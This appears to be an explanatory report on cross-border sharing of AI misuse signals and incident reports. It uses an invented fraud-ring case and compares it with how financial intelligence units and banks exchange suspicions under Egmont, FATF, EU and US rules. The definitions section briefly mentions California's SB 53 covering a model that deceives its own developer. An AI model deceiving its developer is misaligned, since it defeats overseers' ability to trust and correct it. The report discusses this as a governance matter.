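# Sharing AI misuse and incident signals across borders under data localization rules

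## What is a misuse signal, and why do borders get in its way?

AI developers, the companies that train and operate advanced AI models, can see a good deal of what people do with their systems, including some criminal activity. For example, a developer's staff may notice a user asking a chatbot to translate messages for a romance scam or repair malware. The developer, the victims, the suspects and the police who could act may all be in different countries. Whether the developer can share what it knows then depends on privacy law, secrecy law and rules about where companies must keep data. Governments have faced a similar problem with money laundering since the 1990s, when national agencies began sharing suspicions about payments with one another. Their system is the obvious precedent for AI.

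Two kinds of information may need to cross a border. A misuse signal is information suggesting that someone is using an AI system to cause harm. It can range from a single network address to a full account record. An incident report, sent to an authority or an affected party, describes harm, a security breach or a loss of control involving an AI system. The suspect in a misuse signal is a user, but an incident may be the fault of the developer, which often writes the report.

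That gives the developer a reason to keep quiet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term "detection asymmetry" for this situation, in which developers are the ones who see safety problems and also decide whether anyone else hears of them. India's answer is a national incident database where reporting carries no threat of penalty. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out that reports can also come from users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident.

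Information sharing and incident reporting also differ in direction and timing. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards institute NIST, describes sharing as continuous and many-sided, and reporting as a one-way formal notice from industry to an authority within a set time after the event. The slides also warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a reporting duty. Companies will share less if they fear that doing so could trigger one.

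Definitions of an AI incident vary. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, counts events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in similar terms and sets a reporting deadline of 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest. California's SB 53 covers fewer events: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control, where either causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that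 materially raises such a risk. Developers have 15 days to report these, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

A chatbot-assisted fraud that empties someone's savings is arguably an incident under the OECD's definition, because the use of an AI system led to harm to property, but it almost certainly isn't one under California's. So misuse and incidents overlap, and one fraud can call for a misuse signal, an incident report or both.

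### A fraud ring with two accounts

The following case is invented. A fraud ring in an unknown location runs a fake investment scheme aimed at people in Germany. It uses a US developer's model to write messages and translate victims' replies, and it used a Chinese developer's model to produce the code for a bogus trading website. The ring registered its accounts with both developers using the same email address. Victims visit the site, watch their supposed profits grow, and send their savings from German banks to accounts that the ring controls.

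| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | The email address, the network addresses from which the ring logs in, and the text of the conversations, including victims' names and the sums the ring mentions | Proof that anyone lost money; the website; any sign of the Chinese account |
| Chinese developer | The same email address, the website's code and its domain name | Any trace of the victims; a firm reason to suspect fraud, since the code for an honest trading site would look much the same |
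| German police and banks | The victims' complaints, the payments, the receiving account numbers and the website's domain name | The email address, the ring's identity, and the knowledge that it uses AI at all |

The US and Chinese developers have the same email address in their records, the Chinese developer and the Germans have the same domain name, and the US developer and the Germans have the same victims' names. None of the three can discover these matches without comparing records.

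Most of the story has real precedents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that used ChatGPT to help run investment, romance and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, banned the accounts and passed indicators to other companies and to authorities. Users in the network wrote of victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI had only the scammers' account and could not verify the losses. In an earlier case, OpenAI (2025) banned accounts, probably also run from Cambodia, that were writing fake job offers in six languages, including German. There is weaker evidence for scammers using models from two developers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware and asked it about further automation through DeepSeek, a Chinese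 model, which shows only that they intended to use both.

### What a signal can contain

The least revealing kind of signal is a description of a method. OpenAI, for instance, describes many scams as a cold approach, then an appeal to strong emotion, then a demand for money. A bank or another developer can use such a description to adjust its filters, brief its staff or warn customers. It doesn't identify any suspect or victim, so nobody can use it to look up a particular account.

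The next kind of signal is the technical indicator, such as a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents), a domain name or a network address. Security teams have exchanged these for years. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) explains that a recipient can log an indicator's appearance, monitor it actively, or block it. A hash almost never points to the wrong file, but an attacker can get a new one by making a trivial change to the file. Network addresses are harder to change but less exact, because many customers of a cloud host or a private network service may share one, and blocking it then affects bystanders too. Blocking domain names can be very effective. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre runs a filtering service for public bodies that blocked more than 160 million look-ups in 2021, out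 of 602 billion. If a similar service in Germany had the ring's domain name, it could keep the next victim off the site without learning who built it.

Paine and colleagues rank indicators by how painful they are for an attacker to change, with hashes at the bottom and methods at the top. Descriptions of methods, which expose the fewest people, therefore also stay useful longest. But they are less precise, because innocent behaviour can fit them too, and it takes trained analysts to tell the difference.

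An account identifier is an email address, a username, a telephone number or a bank account number. The recipient searches its own records for the identifier, so it knows where to look if it finds a match. In one espionage case, OpenAI (2025) noted that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that, according to outside reports, also sent phishing messages. Since May 2026, France's central bank has hosted a register built on this kind of data alone. Payment firms use it to list account numbers they suspect are used for fraud, without names, for up to 13 months.

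A match can still be wrong, or lead to someone whose account criminals have stolen, and the person harmed by such a mistake is usually neither the sender nor the recipient of the signal. Companies in the Lantern programme exchange signals about child sexual abuse. The Tech Coalition, the industry alliance that runs Lantern, says in *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* that these companies investigate for themselves before they act. They shared 2,047,982 signals between 2023 and 2025 and took 353,806 enforcement actions, but these totals don't show how many signals were mistaken. BSR, a consultancy that examined the programme before its launch, found in its *Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) that some participants might act on a signal automatically. It warned that people could wrongly lose their accounts and, if governments obtained and misused signals,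 could be arbitrarily arrested.

The text of a conversation is the most revealing kind of signal. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes a status report that scammers had ChatGPT write, listing each victim's identity, the staff assigned to that victim and the sum the ring hoped to extract in the end. Police with such a text could warn victims before the last payment. But they would also read about the private affairs of victims who never agreed to it, and perhaps of people the scammers held captive, since some conversations in the 2026 Cambodian case referred to apparent detention and attempts to escape. BSR classed text from private communications as "high-risk" and wanted companies to complete a checklist before uploading any.

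The natural compromise is to remove whatever is sensitive and share the rest, but Paine and colleagues write that an indicator without context is of little use because the recipient cannot judge whether to watch it or block it. In their experience, people hold back more in large groups and in groups whose members don't trust each other much. An exchange that spans several legal systems is likely to have both problems.

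### What a bank does with a suspicion

In the invented case, one of the German banks can at least file a suspicious transaction report, a confidential report in which a bank or similar firm tells its government that it suspects crime (in the US and UK, a suspicious activity report). The report goes to the financial intelligence unit (FIU), the national agency that analyses such reports and passes results to the police and to foreign counterparts. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the anti-money-laundering standards that countries are expected to follow. FIUs also have a worldwide association, the Egmont Group, which has 186 members according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. The group runs a secure network, and its *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units*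 (2025) bind its members.

The glossary to those rules separates raw "information" from "financial intelligence", which is what analysts produce from it. A suspicious transaction report is raw information, and so is a misuse signal, because it reports something odd that nobody has yet established as a crime.

People in this field also distinguish strategic information, which describes patterns and methods, from operational information, which identifies particular people, accounts or cases. Guidance for FIUs from the Egmont Group (2025) gives trends and emerging risks as examples of strategic information, and specific transactions and links between entities as examples of operational information. Strategic exchange is legally simpler, so countries tend to start there. In a survey on partnerships between authorities and companies for FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026),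 over 75% of jurisdictions reported sharing typical patterns and warning signs. Just over half took part in what FATF calls "deep" operational exchange, which can include case files, transaction data or customer records.

In AI misuse, a description of a method is strategic information, while account identifiers and conversations are operational. Technical indicators are harder to classify. The hash of a malicious file comes from a particular case but identifies no person, whereas a network address may be traceable to someone's home.

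### Three kinds of legal obstacle

"Data localization" has no official definition, and people use it for several kinds of law. The OECD's *A Preliminary Mapping of Data Localisation Measures* defines it as an explicit requirement to store or process data inside the country. If China applied such a rule to chatbot records, the Chinese developer would have to keep the ring's account file on a server in China, but the rule alone would not stop the developer from sending a copy abroad.

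A transfer restriction allows a copy of data to leave the country only on stated conditions. OECD and WTO (2026) treat such rules separately from requirements to store data within the country. German police who want to send a victim's complaint to the US developer must first meet European law's conditions for sending personal data outside the EU.

A blocking rule forbids handing data to foreign authorities without domestic approval or an international agreement. Such a rule would prevent the Chinese developer from answering a German prosecutor's letter until a Chinese authority had agreed.

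OECD's *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* counted 100 localization measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds of them both required data to be stored locally and banned sending it abroad. Businesses in payments, cloud computing and air travel gave the OECD evidence that such measures can leave them more exposed to fraud and cyberattack, even though governments often defend these laws on security grounds.

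Law is only one obstacle to sharing, even within one country. When FATF asked governments why they sometimes restrict what they share with companies, they cited a lack of legal gateways, which are provisions that permit disclosures secrecy or privacy law would otherwise forbid. They also cited limited resources, poor technology, and each side's fear that the other would misuse or leak the material. A German officer who is legally allowed to write to the US developer may still decide not to.

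## How do financial intelligence units exchange suspicions across borders?

Suppose one victim in the invented case, a pensioner in Munich, has sent €40,000 to an account at a bank in Japan. The pensioner's bank finds the payments unusual for the customer and files a suspicious transaction report with Germany's FIU. For the report to be useful, its contents must reach someone in Japan who can identify the account's owner, and then the police in one or both countries.

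FATF and the Egmont Group both set standards for these exchanges. FATF addresses two recommendations to governments. Recommendation 29 covers what an FIU does at home, and Recommendation 40 covers cooperation between authorities of different countries outside formal legal assistance. The Egmont Group's principles are working rules for the FIUs. The heads of its member FIUs last revised them in July 2025. An FIU that joins the Egmont Group also accepts the two FATF recommendations.

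The principles open by stating that they are binding, yet AMLA's *Final Report* (2026), a set of draft standards from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, calls them "non-binding". Both descriptions are fair. *Effective informal operational and strategic information exchange* (2025), a practical guide for FIUs from the Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC, explains that the principles bind FIUs through their voluntary membership of the Egmont Group. But they are not legislation, and an FIU whose national law forbids a disclosure has to obey the law. The Egmont Group does enforce the principles to some extent. According to its *Annual Report 2024–2025*, it reviewed two formal complaints that year and found the FIUs concerned in breach of some requirements. It can also suspend a member's access to its secure network, as it did with Colombia's FIU, according to AMLP Forum's *Egmont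 Group issues statement on FIU Colombia*.

### At the national FIU

The FIU that receives the Munich bank's report has many others to review. Egmont members received 22.6 million suspicious transaction reports in 2024, far more than analysts could study one by one. The Egmont Group's advisory *Operational Guidance for FIU Activities and the Exchange of Information* (2013, updated 2024) suggests grading cases as high, medium or low priority. Analysts search for every report about the same person or company, then compare surnames, telephone numbers and addresses to find people who are connected. Under Recommendation 29, FIUs should do both this operational analysis and strategic analysis.

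Recommendation 29 matters for foreign cases too, because an FIU can only send abroad what it can obtain at home, such as the name of a company's owner. Under the Egmont principles, an FIU should be able to ask the reporting bank further questions and consult financial, administrative and police records. It should also have the power to share with foreign FIUs any information that Recommendation 29 requires it to have access to.

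If the German analyst finds that two more banks have reported payments to the same Japanese account, that is a good reason to contact Japan, whereas a foreign connection alone would not be. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC advise an FIU to make a preliminary assessment first, and to send a request only if the answer is likely to help and the FIU can reasonably expect a good and timely reply.

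### Telling and asking

Germany's FIU can send Japan's FIU information without being asked, which is called a spontaneous disclosure. No reply is needed. Under the Egmont Group's sample cover letter, the information is for intelligence purposes only, and the recipient agrees to keep it confidential, use it only for the stated purpose, and get written permission before passing it outside the agency. If the disclosure leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, the recipient should try to tell the sender how useful it was.

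A disclosure may lead the Japanese authorities to act against the account holder, but Germany won't necessarily receive any information in return. Germany's FIU has to send a request to learn who owns the account and where the money went next.

Egmont Group members sent one another 22,625 requests in 2024 and made 106,736 spontaneous disclosures to foreign FIUs and other foreign authorities, according to the group. The requests amount to about one for every thousand suspicious transaction reports. The totals depend on how many FIUs answer the group's annual survey, and a single request may concern one person or more than fifty. Growth is hard to judge. Money Laundering Bulletin's *Global exchange* reports 22,538 "exchanges" for 2017, when the group was smaller. If those were requests, the number has barely changed, but the two counts may not measure the same thing.

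A request takes more work to write than a disclosure. The requesting FIU should describe the case, the grounds for suspicion and the link with the other country. It should include names, dates of birth, account numbers and transactions where it has them. It should also state what it wants to know, for what period, and how it will use the answer. If it is asking on behalf of the police or another agency, it should name that agency. On the Egmont Group's sample form, the requester also states whether formal investigations or court proceedings are under way and whether it expects to seize assets.

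These details allow the other FIU to work out whether it may lawfully answer, and they also limit what anyone can ask for. Under the principles, a request must be specific and go no further than is necessary and proportionate, and the requester must justify asking about an unusually long period. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC tell FIUs to avoid "fishing expeditions".

The same thinking explains the rule on mass requests. An FIU that writes to several countries at once must explain what connects the case to those countries, and it should not use a large distribution list unless it can justify the link to every recipient. So the German analyst may not ask all the other members whether they have heard of the fraud ring. This rule spares other FIUs many pointless searches and keeps suspects' names from circulating worldwide. But an FIU must therefore already know roughly where to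 look. In a bank fraud it often does, because the payment went to an account in a particular country. The US developer in the invented case has an email address and some network addresses, which may give little indication of where the ring is.

Some countries' laws also require the two FIUs to sign a memorandum of understanding before they exchange anything. The Egmont Group prefers that members exchange information without one, and recommends that members who need one sign it before a case arises. Members signed 33 memoranda at the group's July 2026 meeting in Baku, according to the *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs’ Statement* (2026).

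### Getting an answer

Japan's FIU should acknowledge the request and then make the enquiries it could make in a domestic case. If it needs to question the Japanese bank, the advisory guidance suggests discussing this with Germany's FIU first, in case contacting the bank would harm the German investigation.

The principles encourage an FIU to send at least an interim, partial or negative response within 30 business days, but there is no fixed deadline for a complete answer. It is unclear how often members meet the 30-business-day target. The operating statistics in the Egmont Group's annual report cover requests, disclosures and many kinds of domestic report, but not response times.

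Six weeks is far too long to wait when trying to stop a payment, though it may be fine for tracing a company's owners. The Egmont Group acknowledges that early action in fraud cases makes authorities significantly more likely to recover the money. An FIU can therefore mark a request as urgent, but it has to justify the urgency. It should deal with consent to pass the answer on at the same time, to avoid further correspondence later. It should not send an urgent request for something the police have already asked for through another channel. The other FIU should do its best to reply within the time stated, and if it disagrees that the matter is urgent, the two should talk.

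The 2025 revision also added a principle that FIUs should be able to exchange quickly whatever information a country needs to suspend a transaction. Whether Japan's FIU could then halt the payment itself depends on national law. Of the 139 FIUs that answered the group's 2025 survey, 97 could postpone or suspend transactions, 58 could freeze funds or other assets, and 18 could seize them. The principles encourage members to find out what a counterpart can do before making a request. Since 2024 the group has also run a rapid response programme for cyber-enabled fraud.

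An FIU that doesn't want to answer needs a reason, and the principles rule some reasons out.

| Reason for refusing a request | Do the principles allow it? |
|---|---|
| The case also involves tax | No |
| Banks owe their customers secrecy | No, except where lawyers' professional secrecy or legal privilege applies |
| An investigation or court case is under way in the country that received the request | Only if helping would impede it |
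| The requesting FIU is a different kind of authority | No |
| The requesting FIU cannot protect the information | Yes |
| The requesting FIU does not reciprocate, or repeatedly cooperates badly | Yes |

The prohibitions in the upper part of the table come almost word for word from FATF's interpretive note to Recommendation 40. The recommendations support the principles most here, because FATF's standards are written for governments, which can add exceptions to the bank secrecy laws that an FIU cannot waive.

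Financial intelligence units (FIUs) don't always comply with requests for information, sometimes because national law prevents it. In an Egmont Group project on the financing of the terrorist group ISIL, such laws kept several FIUs from sharing information while an investigation or a formal request for legal assistance was under way. The Egmont Group observes that these laws stop an exchange just when it could be most useful.

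Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC define reciprocity as the capacity and practice of obtaining and sharing similar information, and expect each FIU to provide as much as its own law permits. Reciprocity does not require FIUs to have access to the same databases, and an FIU with few powers can still exchange information with one that has many.

### Police, civil servants and judges

Countries set up their FIUs in different ways. Of the 139 in the 2025 survey, 102 were administrative agencies, 18 belonged to law enforcement, 2 were judicial and 17 were hybrids. Japan's, for example, is part of the National Police Agency. Only 22 of the 139 carried out criminal investigations or prosecutions.

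This could easily have made exchange impossible, because in many legal systems administrative agencies, police forces and courts may each deal only with their foreign equivalents. The principles avoid the problem by treating any two FIUs as counterparts because they do the same job. An administrative FIU may not refuse a police FIU's request on the grounds that it belongs to the police.

The sending FIU might still worry about what happens to its information inside a police force. Under a rule the Egmont Group introduced in 2025, if other authorities have direct access to the receiving FIU's data, that FIU must store foreign information separately, so that those authorities can open it only as far as the sending FIU has agreed. Without this rule, a detective with a login could read a foreign report that the sender had meant only for the FIU's analysts.

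Political pressure is another concern, since every FIU, whatever its legal type, sits inside a larger part of government. In 2025 the heads of FIUs agreed to make certain features of operational independence a core requirement of Egmont Group membership. The group's *News and Events* (2026) lists new guidance on the subject from November 2026.

Police in one country may also want information from an FIU in another, which is called diagonal cooperation. FIUs may decline such requests. If they do take part, the Egmont Group recommends that the request go through the FIU in the police force's own country. An investigator in Munich who wanted information from Japan's FIU would ask Germany's FIU to write to it. The investigator must make clear who wants the information and why.

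### Prior consent

Japan's FIU might reply that the account belongs to a student, who forwarded the pensioner's money to a cryptocurrency exchange on the day it arrived. The German analyst would then have the student's name, but could share it with the Munich police only if Japan's FIU allowed it.

Under the principles, a recipient may use information only for the purpose for which it was requested or supplied. To pass the information to another authority or use it for a new purpose, the recipient needs the sending FIU's prior consent. This requirement, which practitioners also call the third-party rule, applies to administrative and court use as well as police work.

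The sending FIU has good reasons to want this control. Japanese police may already be watching the student, and an early arrest or interview in another country could ruin their case. The student may also be another victim, whose account the ring has taken over. An FIU that cannot predict who will read its information may well send less of it.

If every recipient had to write back for permission, though, cases would stall. The principles therefore oblige an FIU to grant consent promptly and as broadly as possible. It should refuse only if passing the information on would

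- fall outside the scope of its own rules on money laundering and terrorist financing,
- possibly impair a criminal investigation,
- be clearly disproportionate to the legitimate interests of a person or of its own state, or
- conflict with fundamental principles of its national law.

A refusal must be explicit and include an explanation. If the sending FIU does not explicitly refuse, the requesting FIU may assume it has consent to pass the information to the authorities it named in its request.

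Members adopted this rule on assumed consent in May 2022, on the recommendation of a project on impediments to information exchange. AMLA describes one such impediment within the EU, where FIUs repeatedly ask one another for consent, case by case, which causes delay and takes up staff time. Under the rule, if the German request named the Munich police and Japan's reply doesn't mention consent, the German analyst can send the student's name to Munich the same day.

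Consent is assumed only for the authorities named in the request. If the German tax office later takes an interest in the student, the analyst has to ask Japan again. The rule on assumed consent mentions only requests, not spontaneous disclosures. If Germany's FIU sends Japan a report unasked and wants detectives there to act on it, it should say so when it sends the report. Otherwise, Japan's FIU has to ask for permission.

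The sample form in the Egmont Group's guidance does not fully reflect the change. On it, a requesting FIU still promises not to disclose anything outside its agency without "prior written permission". The principles ought to prevail because they are binding and the guidance is advisory, but a cautious official might reasonably wait for written permission.

An FIU that allows its information to be passed to the police may still not allow its use in court. FIUs often share material only as a lead, and prosecutors who need evidence then apply for it through mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure between states. The Egmont Group, FATF, INTERPOL and UNODC describe that procedure as slow and not always effective, and they see exchange between FIUs as a way to identify people and act before the money disappears. The Munich police would learn from Japan's FIU whose bank records they need,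 and a German prosecutor would then formally request them.

Once the case is over or further along, the German FIU should tell Japan's FIU how it used the answer, if asked and able. The cryptocurrency exchange may be in a third country, and if so, the two FIUs can bring in that country's FIU with consent.

### The Egmont Secure Web and FIU.net

FIUs need a channel that outsiders cannot read. The Egmont Group, an association of FIUs founded in 1995, launched the Egmont Secure Web for this purpose in 1997. The group's members own the network jointly and moved to a new version in 2023. Only authorised staff may use it. The group advises FIUs to check it every day, which suggests that some check it less often.

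Members may use another network if it is at least as secure, and the principles name FIU.net as an example. FIU.net is the EU's own system, and the EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive makes it the only channel for exchange between member states' FIUs. The European Commission took over its management after a data protection dispute about the previous host, Europol, and an updated version went live in early 2025. The European Union's *Article 73 Transitional management of FIU.net* (2024) requires the Commission to hand the system to AMLA by 10 July 2027. AMLA will then be able to let FIUs from outside the EU connect, according to IFC Review's *EU financial crime intelligence sharing platform upgrade goes live*.

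Messages sent over a secure channel can still be hard to use. AMLA found that FIUs on FIU.net often attach documents that vary in format and detail, so recipients have to write back with questions. Its draft standards replace these attachments with common templates for requests, replies, spontaneous disclosures, feedback and forwarded reports. AMLA sent the standards to the Commission for adoption in July 2026, and full integration with FIU.net is due by July 2028 (AMLA, 2026).

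The templates also go further than the Egmont Group's approach to consent. The form preselects general consent, which lets the receiving FIU pass the information to any competent authority in its country. The sending FIU can instead limit consent to particular authorities or forbid onward sharing, but it has to give a reason if it grants less than the other FIU asked for. AMLA considered making restricted consent the default, but concluded that FIUs would have to override that setting in most cases because the directive already obliges them to consent as broadly as possible. It accepts that its choice provides less security by default. AMLA had no figures on how much time or money the present system takes, so it based its expected savings on the experience of its staff and of national FIUs.

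### The EU's duty to forward reports

Germany's FIU would have had less discretion if the pensioner's money had gone to Portugal instead of Japan. FIUs in the EU must forward a suspicious transaction report that concerns another member state, whereas the Egmont principles only encourage spontaneous disclosures. Some of the 106,736 disclosures in 2024 may well be these mandatory reports.

It isn't always obvious which reports "concern" another country. The Portuguese account is an easy case, but a report might also mention a suspect who once lived in Portugal or a company with one Portuguese director. FIUs have each developed their own practices, and AMLA (2026) acknowledges that the differences cause delay and legal uncertainty. In July 2026 it proposed common criteria. A report that meets them would go to the other country either in full, as a "cross-border report", or as a short set of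 key data, called a "cross-border dissemination". Because the criteria use structured data, FIU.net could apply them automatically, and officials would need to judge fewer cases themselves. AMLA hopes this will keep FIUs from sharing too much or too little.

The proposal is still a draft. Comments closed on 6 October 2026, according to MLex's *EU anti-money laundering body seeks views on cross-border data-sharing rules* (2026).

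Besides writing standards and running the network, AMLA will coordinate joint analyses, in which FIUs from several countries work on one case together, and organise peer reviews of national FIUs. Only six delegates from national FIUs had joined it by the end of 2025, according to AMLA's *2025 Annual Report Key Achievements* (2026). It is expected to be fully operational in 2028, according to Transparency International EU's *FIUs EU institutional framework* (2026).

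The Egmont Group's next strategic plan could also require members to share information more systematically, Money Laundering Bulletin reports, and the group is developing a matching system for the Secure Web. FIUs still receive reports that they cannot match across borders, according to *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's summary of an October 2026 meeting of officials, banks and researchers. The participants also thought that geopolitical tension was straining the trust that sharing depends on.

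## When may banks share suspicions with one another and with partners abroad?

FIUs depend on reports from banks, and each bank sees only its own accounts. In the invented case, the Munich bank knows that a pensioner has begun sending large sums to Japan. The Japanese bank knows that a student's account receives money from abroad and forwards it the same day. Either pattern could be innocent. If the two banks shared this information, they might recognise a fraud within minutes, whereas an exchange between FIUs can take weeks.

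In most countries, banks may not exchange information about particular suspects even with other banks in the same country, according to U4's *Public-private partnerships for financial information sharing*, a research review from an anti-corruption centre. This helps criminals, because most laundering schemes use accounts at several institutions, and a customer who loses one account can open another elsewhere.

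### Secrecy, tipping off and lawsuits

Banks owe their customers secrecy, and privacy law also restricts what they may do with customers' data. Some regulators want to keep these safeguards. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy authorities, argued in a 2023 letter that fighting crime is a public task, and that information arising from suspicious transaction reports should therefore stay with public authorities. If banks exchanged suspicions freely, an innocent customer could lose accounts at all of them because of one bank's mistake.

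Banks must also avoid tipping off, the offence of letting a suspect learn about a report or an investigation. A suspect who finds out can move the money, and each additional bank that knows makes a leak more likely. US law is especially strict, and a bank may not reveal whether it has filed a suspicious activity report. FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025), guidance from the US FIU, explains that if banks could produce records whenever they had filed nothing, failing to produce them in other cases would reveal that a report had been filed.

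Banks also fear that customers whose details they share will sue for breach of privacy. Many US banks have been wary of sharing information about suspected fraud because they weren't confident that the law would protect them, according to American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*. Since such sharing is usually voluntary and often benefits the receiving bank more than the sender, even a small legal risk can discourage it.

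Governments have responded with legal gateways, which differ in whom they cover and how well they protect the sender.

| Gateway | Who may share | What | With whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 314(b), US | Banks and other firms that must run an anti-money-laundering programme | Information on suspected money laundering or terrorism and, in FinCEN's view, fraud | Other firms in the scheme, nearly all in the US | No liability for sharing, if the firm meets the conditions |
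| FinCEN's 2025 guidance, US | US financial firms | The facts behind a suspicion, but not the report or whether one exists | Foreign financial firms | None, beyond FinCEN's view that the Bank Secrecy Act allows it |
| COSMIC, Singapore | Participating banks | Details of customers who raise concerns in three areas of risk | One another, with the regulator able to see everything | Protection by statute |
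| JMLIT+, UK | Authorities and member companies | Methods, names, accounts and some bulk data | Other members, and each company's own group worldwide | Protection for companies that act in good faith |
| Article 75, EU | Firms with anti-money-laundering duties and, in some cases, authorities | Information that can include personal data, within the limits of privacy law | Members of the same partnership | A legal basis for sharing, after a check by supervisors |

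### Section 314(b)

Congress authorized US banks to share suspicions with one another in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001 in response to the September 11 attacks. Under the current federal rule, eCFR's *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, a bank that wants to share must file a notice with FinCEN and renew it every year. Before sharing, it must take reasonable steps to check that the other bank has also filed a notice. The recipient must keep the information secure and may use it only to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to keep an account or carry out a transaction, or to comply with anti-money-laundering rules.

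In return, the bank gets a "safe harbour" from liability for sharing the information or for not telling the customer. A bank that breaks one of the conditions loses this protection. The scheme is open to casinos, insurers and money transfer firms as well as banks, but not to an AI developer, which has no duty to run an anti-money-laundering programme.

The rule mentions only money laundering and terrorism, so banks were unsure whether they could use it for scams. FinCEN published a fact sheet in June 2026 to settle this. Clyde & Co's *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing* (2026) explains that money laundering involves the proceeds of certain crimes, and the legal list of those crimes includes many kinds of fraud. FinCEN concludes that a bank that suspects fraud may share its suspicion under the safe harbour without first finding that anyone is laundering the proceeds.

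Banks may share security camera footage, network addresses and warning signs, such as a newly added payee followed by a large transfer, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The law firm Curtis (2026) notes that they may do so while the transaction is still happening. They also don't need a reason to think that the information concerns any particular customer of the recipient, so a bank can send others a list of suspicious devices or behaviours to look out for, much like the technical indicators that security teams exchange.

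The safe harbour's protection is uncertain. Daniel Stipano, a lawyer who spent over 30 years at a US banking regulator, told American Banker that no court has tested it and a judge might not agree that it covers fraud. A later administration could also rewrite the fact sheet. A banking trade group has therefore asked Congress and regulators for clearer protection.

Few firms use section 314(b). FinCEN's *Information Sharing Insights* counted over 7,000 participating institutions at the end of 2019. Berkovic's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a post on a compliance software vendor's blog, reports that the number fell from 7,790 in fiscal year 2023 to about 6,100 in fiscal 2024. More than 324,000 firms file reports with FinCEN, though not all of them are eligible to join. Only about 1% of the suspicious activity reports filed in fiscal 2024 mentioned an exchange under section 314(b).

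Some firms may have forgotten to renew their notices. But the scheme also gives them little reason to take part. Firms have no duty to answer the questions they receive, and a bank whose questions go unanswered soon stops asking. Berkovic adds that bank examiners have rarely criticised a bank for staying out but can criticise a participant for any mistake. In July 2026 the FDIC, a US banking regulator, encouraged the banks it supervises to join, so this may be changing.

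### From a US bank to a German one

Suppose the fraud ring also has an account at a New York bank, and three customers of the Munich bank have sent payments to that account. The New York bank has filed a suspicious activity report and wants to warn the Munich bank.

Under FinCEN's 2025 guidance, the U.S. bank may tell the Munich bank who owns the account, which payments arrived and when, and which network addresses the owner logs in from. It may also pass on an alert from its monitoring software. But it must remove anything that would reveal whether it filed a report, such as an analyst's opinion that the payments are suspicious. The Munich bank may well guess that a report exists, but FinCEN does not treat sharing facts from which a sensible person could infer a report as, on its own, disclosing one.

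The New York bank can therefore share nearly everything except its conclusion, which is awkward but workable. The guidance's lack of new legal protection is a bigger problem. FinCEN states only that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law on money laundering, generally does not prohibit such sharing. It does not address other federal privacy laws, state law or foreign law. If a customer sues, the New York bank cannot rely on the guidance as it could on the safe harbour. The guidance also does not help the Munich bank reply, because European law determines whether it can.

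Further limits apply to information that the New York bank received from another US bank under section 314(b). The New York bank may pass it to a foreign bank only for the purposes that the rule allows. Clyde & Co notes that the safe harbour covers the disclosure only if US law also requires the foreign bank to run an anti-money-laundering programme. This condition applies even to a foreign branch of the same corporate family if it is a separate affiliate or subsidiary.

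### The UK and Singapore

The UK's first attempt at an information-sharing gateway between banks shows that permission alone may achieve little. The Criminal Finances Act 2017 allowed banks to share suspicions of money laundering with one another, and removed the risk of a tipping-off offence if they did so in good faith. FATF reports that banks used the gateway six times between 2020 and 2021 and not at all since.

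A second law, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, lets regulated firms in the UK share information directly with one another to prevent, detect or investigate economic crime. In one case reported by the UK authorities, a bank warned a second bank about a customer who had deposited large amounts of cash and quickly moved the money to the second bank. The second bank found a network that had moved over £10 million. It restricted more than £1 million and sent seven warnings to other institutions. Police obtained orders freezing £159,000, and criminal investigations are still open.

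JMLIT+, the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, works differently because the authorities take part. It is a standing public-private partnership in which authorities and companies exchange information about crime. It began as a pilot in 2015 and belongs to the National Crime Agency. According to U4, it has more than 200 members, including telecoms, technology and social media companies as well as banks. In 2022, it helped the Ministry of Defence's police find 45 accounts they hadn't known about in a suspected defence contract fraud, which led to the freezing of £53 million. Banks also supply large sets of data, which a joint team of public and private analysts searches for new suspects.

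Members must not pass JMLIT+ information to outsiders, but a bank can share it within its own group worldwide. A multinational bank can therefore look for the same suspect in its foreign branches without waiting for two FIUs to correspond. Many other partnerships have confidentiality agreements that forbid a bank to send suspicious transaction reports to its affiliates abroad, according to research cited by U4.

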